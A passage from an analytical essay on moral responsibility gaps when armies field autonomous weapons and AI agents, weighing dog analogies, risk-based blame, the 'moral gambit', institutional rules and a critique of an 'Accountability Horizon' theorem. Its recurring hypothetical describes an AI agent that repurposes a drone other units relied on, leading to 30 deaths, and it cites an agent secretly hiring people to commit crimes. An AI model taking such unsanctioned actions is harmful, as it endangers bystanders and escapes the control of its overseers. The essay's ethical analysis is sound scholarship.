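Crootof also compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers and animals, which can act independently but may be unable to commit a war crime. She finds no accountability gap for child soldiers, because using them is itself a war crime and a commander who does so should also be liable for their unlawful acts. No such ban covers agents, so a commander who uses one has not necessarily done anything wrong.

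A military working dog is a harder case, because armies use dogs lawfully. In an article for Just Security, Crootof suggests that animals may be the best analogy, since they act independently and training can change how they act. Suppose a handler sends a dog into a dark house to find a gunman. She can't predict its route or how it will react to a screaming child. If it bites the child, nobody will hold the dog morally responsible, but people will expect the handler to answer for the bite. She seems to be responsible for the dog even though she could not have listed everything it might do. Himmelreich admits in a note that his definition of a responsibility gap seems to cover animals too, which makes him ask why such gaps would be a problem.

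Some writers defend autonomous weapons by comparing them to dogs. The Strategy Bridge's *Autonomous Weapons* (2017) argues that armies accepted this kind of autonomy long ago, and that better sensors are making weapons more like dogs and less like the crude automatic killers of the last century. *The Robot Dogs of War* compares autonomous weapons with working dogs and mercenaries, and concludes that some of the most common objections to the weapons are overstated or misguided.

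But people accept working dogs under particular conditions. The handler has trained with her dog and knows its temperament. She may know, for example, that it is nervous around children. Everybody else knows roughly what dogs do, just as everybody knows what a candle does in Matthias's example. A dog can bite or knock down only people near it, and the handler is usually close enough to call it off.

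Close supervision may not be essential. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* (2016) describes the US Navy's dolphins and sea lions, which hunt for mines and recover objects in open water, out of their trainers' sight. The animals adapt to changes without direction, and the trainers rely on certification and constant practice with them. The article also cites *Florida v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a dog's certification and continued training as adequate evidence that its alerts were reliable. However, the Navy's animals carry no weapons, so a trainer can accept the risk of letting them out of sight.

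A dog can cause harm indirectly even though its physical reach is short. If it misses a buried bomb, soldiers may walk onto the bomb because they trust the dog. In this respect the dog resembles the agent that moved the drone. But the soldiers and the dog's handler know that the soldiers are relying on the dog, and the handler can tell them when it is tired or the wind is wrong. The agent's commander didn't know that anyone was relying on the drone above the road.

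The dog is therefore a poor example for the parity objection. Its handler can't predict its movements, but she can describe what kinds of harm it might do, and to whom, and can weigh these before she releases it. The bounded-envelope premise requires this kind of knowledge.

An agent can meet some of the same conditions. The commander of a well-tested agent whose drones no other unit relied on would be in much the same position as a dog handler. But if an army changes models every month, its commanders are like handlers who get a new dog each month. An agent that supports targeting across a whole theater also affects a far larger area than any dog, and works too fast for its commander to follow. A handler usually finds out at once if the dog bites someone, but the commander whose agent moved the drone might hear about the bus days later and never learn that her agent was involved.

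## Whether a deployer is responsible for accepting unknown outcomes

Some philosophers think a commander is responsible for any harm that follows if she knowingly deploys an agent without being able to know what it might do. If they are right, the bounded-envelope premise could be false of open-ended agents without leaving a responsibility gap. Depending on the argument, her responsibility would rest on the risk she took, her agreement to be held responsible, or the rules of the institution she serves, rather than on a known envelope.

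### Knowingly taking an unknown risk

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), who is not the Army lawyer behind *Command Responsibility*, argues from risk. Suppose politicians or commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and might kill many people. If they fielded it anyway, Miller holds them responsible if and when it does unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. Uwe Steinhoff had argued against Sparrow along similar lines in 2013. The argument has three premises:

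1. The deployer knew, or should have known, that the system might do serious harm that she could not predict.
2. She was free not to field it.
3. Whoever freely takes such a risk is responsible for any unjust harm that results.

None of these premises requires a known envelope, and the case of the unmarked switch supports them. An officer who throws the switch and floods a village can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know what it would do.

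Miller also appeals to the precautionary principle, which he treats as a rule about how to apply other moral rules when people don't know enough to tell whether they are following them. For example, a commander must not attack civilians, so if she can't tell whether her weapon will attack them, the principle gives her a reason not to use it.

But the third premise is too broad. The first hospital to use a new anesthetic knows that a patient might react in a way no trial revealed. If a patient dies of such a reaction, the hospital isn't to blame merely because it knew surprises were possible. The officer at the switch is to blame because she had no good reason to take the risk and could easily have avoided it. The premise should cover only unjustified risks, so the argument applies only to deployers who should not have fielded the system.

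Miller lists several factors that could make an unpredictable weapon more acceptable, such as a small explosive charge, a short range, no learning during the mission, and a battlefield that civilians left long ago. Most of these limit the possible harm, so a deployer who uses them to justify the risk is relying on something much like a known envelope.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a similar problem in criminal law, where a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The agent might, for example, use an online job platform to hire people who don't know what they are taking part in. Krook would hold users liable through intent, recklessness or strict liability, with strict liability applying to risks that are common knowledge. Recklessness usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk, so it fits the narrower version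 of Miller's premise. Strict liability, like Crootof's version for states, doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

### Two commanders take the same gamble

Suppose two commanders, Reyes and Holt, give copies of the same agent the same order in neighboring valleys. They have read the same test reports and set the same limits, and neither has reason to think that another unit relies on her drones. Each agent moves a drone to find vehicles it has lost track of. Nobody needs Reyes's drone where it was, but moving Holt's leads to the deaths of 30 people on a bus, as in the drone case.

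If blame depends on what each commander knew and chose, Holt and Reyes deserve the same amount. Himmelreich's account supports this, because each controlled only whether people faced a risk. Yet most people would expect Holt to face the families and help the investigators, and would find it odd if Reyes did. Philosophers call this problem moral luck, and they disagree about whether someone like Holt is more to blame or only has more to make up for.

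Suppose 1,000 commanders each run one such mission, and each mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending like Holt's. On average, one will. If taking that risk was reckless, all 1,000 commanders did wrong, and an army that disciplines only the unlucky one ignores 999 equal wrongs. But if responsibility depends only on the risk each commander took, Holt is no more responsible for the deaths than the others are. Sparrow thought grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible, and hearing that 1,000 officers took a risk may not satisfy them.

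To show that Holt is responsible for the deaths themselves, the argument has to link the risk to the harm. Plausibly, people are responsible for a harm if it is the kind of harm that made the risk wrong to take. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a playground and one child shoots another, the death is the kind of harm that made his act reckless. If a child instead trips over the gun and breaks a wrist, the man was just as reckless, but the injury has little to do with why his act was reckless.

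If Holt's gamble was wrong because the agent might misidentify a vehicle, the deaths on the bus resemble the broken wrist. They resemble the shooting only if her gamble was wrong because the agent might do harm that nobody had thought of. That description covers the deaths on the bus, but it would cover any unforeseen harm. Anyone who relies on it also needs a reason to think that the risk of unforeseen harm was high enough to make the gamble wrong.

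### The moral gambit

A deployer might instead become responsible by agreeing to be. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a "moral gambit", in which armies use unpredictable autonomous weapons only if somebody accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do, including acts nobody could have predicted. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, explains that the person must accept this responsibility as an individual, willingly and with knowledge of the risk. To support that choice, Taddeo and Blanchard want interpretable systems, well-informed decision makers, audits, and a process for correcting mistakes.

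They allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because anyone who took it with a lethal one would be gambling with other people's lives. They don't claim to close the gap for lethal weapons, which they think armies should not use. But they classify a weapon by the purpose of its use, not its effects. The agent in the drone case was used to watch vehicles and fired nothing, so the ban on lethal gambits would not obviously apply to it, even though 30 people died.

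In one sense, a person can accept an outcome she has never thought of. If a woman guarantees her brother's debts without asking how much he owes, she has to pay whatever the amount turns out to be. She has accepted a rule for dealing with the outcomes without having to imagine each one. But she knows what kind of burden she is taking on, and unlike guilt, a debt can pass from one person to another. If she had also promised to take the blame for anything her brother did, and he then killed someone, she would not be a murderer, though she might owe the victim's family compensation.

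The gambit probably works the same way. A commander who takes it acquires duties to explain what happened, apologize and make amends, and she can't complain when people hold her to them. But she never weighed the lives on the bus against the value of watching six vehicles, because she didn't think of the bus. Blaming her for the deaths would normally imply that she cared too little about the people who died, and her general promise isn't evidence of that. If she is to blame, it is because the gamble was unjustified, and she would then be to blame even without the promise.

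Chomanski doubts that officers who accept responsibility for a machine's acts would face consequences when it goes wrong. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Chomanski cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that US commanders decide whether cases go to trial and have little reason to pursue those that might cast doubt on their own judgment.

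Chomanski also warns that enforcing the gambit could make armies too cautious. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An officer who expects blame for a disaster but not for a delay might likewise hold back a machine that would have saved lives.

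Chomanski grants that the comparison is imperfect, since armies exist partly to inflict harm and their officers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators do. Both criticisms are serious problems for the gambit as a policy, but they don't show that it fails to make anyone responsible. An army's failure to enforce responsibility is not a responsibility gap, because people can be to blame even when nobody punishes them, as may have been true of those behind the Kabul strike.

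### Responsibility assigned by institutions

Armies and governments can also decide in advance who is responsible for what. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. In the chapter's example, the US Navy relieves a ship's captain of command after her crew negligently causes a collision while she is asleep, because she remains responsible for the ship wherever she is. The chapter also argues that nobody may use a system they can't reliably understand in the setting where it will operate. If a chain of command authorizes one anyway, its members are to blame for neglecting their duty to minimize harm.

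The captain's case supports the no-gap view less than it seems to. According to the chapter, leaders lose their posts when they fail to build organizations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, which is a fault the captain could have avoided. If she had trained her crew well and nobody could have foreseen the cause of the collision, removing her might keep other captains alert, but it would not show that she had done anything wrong.

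The ban on poorly understood systems would keep many open-ended agents out of use, which avoids the problem without solving it. The chapter acknowledges that refusing to use AI can also have morally bad consequences. A commander who prefers a slower and less discriminating human process may be accepting deaths she could have prevented.

In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed an approach based on tolerance levels, the failure rates that engineers allow a product to have. A bridge, for example, might have to withstand any flood smaller than the worst in 500 years. If such a flood destroys it, the builder may be to blame, or the regulator if the standard was too lax. If a larger flood destroys a properly built bridge and the standard was reasonable, perhaps nobody is to blame. This approach works when people agree on what counts as a failure. An army could allow its agents one serious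 failure in 1,000 missions, but the testers in the drone case would have counted moving the drone as a success.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) considers what rules people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. The philosopher John Rawls used this "veil of ignorance" to think about fair institutions. A person who knew she would be a general might prefer rules that blame lieutenants. If she might turn out to be either, she would want responsibility to extend to politicians, contractors and officials as well as officers in the field. The article also separates kinds of accountability. A manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, the commander's career might suffer, and somebody else might be criminally liable.

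This approach can apply to people far from the battlefield. The article, from the US Naval Academy, describes computer simulations that defense consultants use to study tactics and that indirectly influence what the military buys. The simulations contained no civilians. Whoever left them out helped determine what equipment officers would have for protecting civilians, but an inquiry into a particular strike would probably never mention that person.

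In the article, however, a person is responsible when an institution fairly holds her responsible. By that definition, any fair enough rules close the responsibility gap, even if nobody did anything wrong. Car insurance can similarly pay an injured driver without establishing who was at fault. Such rules can compensate victims and encourage care, which may be enough for many purposes. But a person who has to pay or loses a promotion under them doesn't necessarily deserve blame for the deaths.

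### A deployer who did everything right

Suppose Holt had also tested her agent in 3,000 realistic missions, given it only the tools it needed, and asked headquarters whether any other unit was using the drones. Headquarters checked its schedule and said none was. She had a strong reason to watch the vehicles, which were about to fire on aircraft carrying food. The risk she took looks justified, so Miller's argument, suitably narrowed, doesn't imply that she is to blame. She also met every standard her institution had set. If she had taken the moral gambit, she would owe the families an explanation, but it is hard to see what she should have done differently.

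Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, argues that such cases are nothing new. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* explains that Heller compares them with a soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. The law treats this as an accident, not a crime. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they create a larger accountability gap than human soldiers do.

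Bo agrees that such a gap exists, but not that it is inevitable. She suspects that people often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how an army chooses its targets. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which the analyst can blame pressure from the commander, the commander can blame the intelligence, and everyone can feel innocent. She also cites a source who told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, an Israeli AI system. Working that way does not meet a high standard of care, whatever his orders were.

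Bo's reply suggests that fewer deployers are careful than armies claim, but some may be. In their case, a defender of the no-gap view could argue that either fielding the agent was unreasonable, and whoever decided to do it is to blame, or it was reasonable, and the deaths were an accident for which nobody has to be blamed. This argument is persuasive if a person was able to judge the whole risk.

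In the drone case, nobody was in a position to foresee the harm, because each officer knew only some of the relevant facts. One could reply that the army should have put someone in that position. That seems fair if the army had been warned that agents take equipment other units rely on, and it would certainly be fair after the first such accident. It is less fair if nobody had yet thought of that kind of harm. The people on the bus still had a right not to be killed, so they may have been wronged even if their deaths were an accident.

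### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no one can properly divide responsibility for some outcomes among individuals. Their model is a group of people and AI agents who influence each other. They assume that any legitimate division of responsibility must satisfy four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a member of the group bears responsibility for an outcome only if it helped to cause the outcome.
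- *Foreseeability Bound*: a member's share of responsibility can't be larger than the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome, given what it did.
- *Non-Vacuity*: at least one member's share is more than trivial.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies when the group contains a loop in which people and AI agents affect each other, as when an agent advises a commander and then adapts to her response. For each AI agent, let *x* be how often it acts outside the range of actions its supervisor would approve, and let *e* be how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's autonomy is the product *xe*. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop.

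The proof has three steps. Some outcomes depend only on what the members of this loop do, so by Attributability only they can be responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga then derive that no member can predict such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each would have to predict agents whose beliefs it can't fully see. By the Foreseeability Bound, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

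Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

The value on the right is the Accountability Horizon, which is about 0.67 for a loop of three members. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, a trading system has three members in its smallest loop and Λ = 0.7, so the shares total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits can't fix this unless they also make the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they point out that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

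The axioms are hard to accept for military use, especially the Foreseeability Bound. Suppose a guard loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a prisoner and pulls the trigger, killing him. The guard could predict the death with a probability of only 1/6, so his share of the responsibility can be at most 1/6, though most people would say he is fully responsible. Nobody else took part, so the shares can't add up to 1, and the axioms conflict even in a case with no AI and no loop.

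Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that the axioms can always be satisfied below the horizon. But their proof relies on the members' probabilities adding up to at least 1, which is false for the guard and for most accidents in war. Under the axiom that limits responsibility to probability, an artillery officer who accepts a 2 percent chance of hitting a farmhouse could bear at most 2 percent of the responsibility for destroying it. This confuses how likely a harm was with how responsible someone is for it.

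Completeness is also doubtful, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. Two soldiers who murder a prisoner together can each be fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention the legal rule of joint and several liability, under which each defendant may owe all the damages. Completeness also rules out accidents for which nobody is responsible, and Sparrow accepted that these happen.

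Attributability is more plausible, but the model takes the loop as given. A general who decided to connect these people and agents doesn't appear in the model unless she is also a member of the loop. Even then, the model leaves out her decision to field the system, and the no-gap arguments are about that decision. The theorem also doesn't cover the deaths on the bus, because they didn't come from a loop alone. The strike officer helped to cause them but had no influence on the agent.

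The theorem is still useful for comparing the other arguments. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that an organization must give up high autonomy, full allocation of responsibility, or the rule that individuals answer only for what they caused and could foresee. Taddeo and Blanchard give up the foresight requirement, since their volunteer answers for acts she could not have predicted. An army that keeps all its agents on narrow tasks gives up high autonomy, while an army that calls the deaths on the bus an accident gives up full allocation of responsibility.

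### Who decides which risks to take

These arguments assume that the deployer chooses which risks to take, but the companies that make the models may also want a say. In its January 2026 memo, the Department of War told officials to use models free of company policies that could restrict lawful military applications, and to add "any lawful use" terms to its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

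In a statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense, but objected that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The two sides did not settle the matter then, and the department later began moving its classified work to other companies' models.

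Under "any lawful use" terms, the department decides which lawful risks to take, so it has a larger share of the responsibility. This is reasonable if the department understands the risks, and elected officials can hold it to account in ways they can't hold a company. But the law doesn't specify how reliable an agent has to be. If a developer has warned that its model is too unreliable for a certain use, and a commander who knows this uses it that way anyway, Miller's argument applies fully to her. On Miller's view, a developer that knew of the danger and supplied the model without restrictions would share the responsibility.

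A developer can warn only about problems it knows of. Anthropic's two restrictions cover uses that people had already identified as dangerous. The agent that moved the drone did not control a weapon or watch Americans, so neither restriction would have stopped an army from using it.
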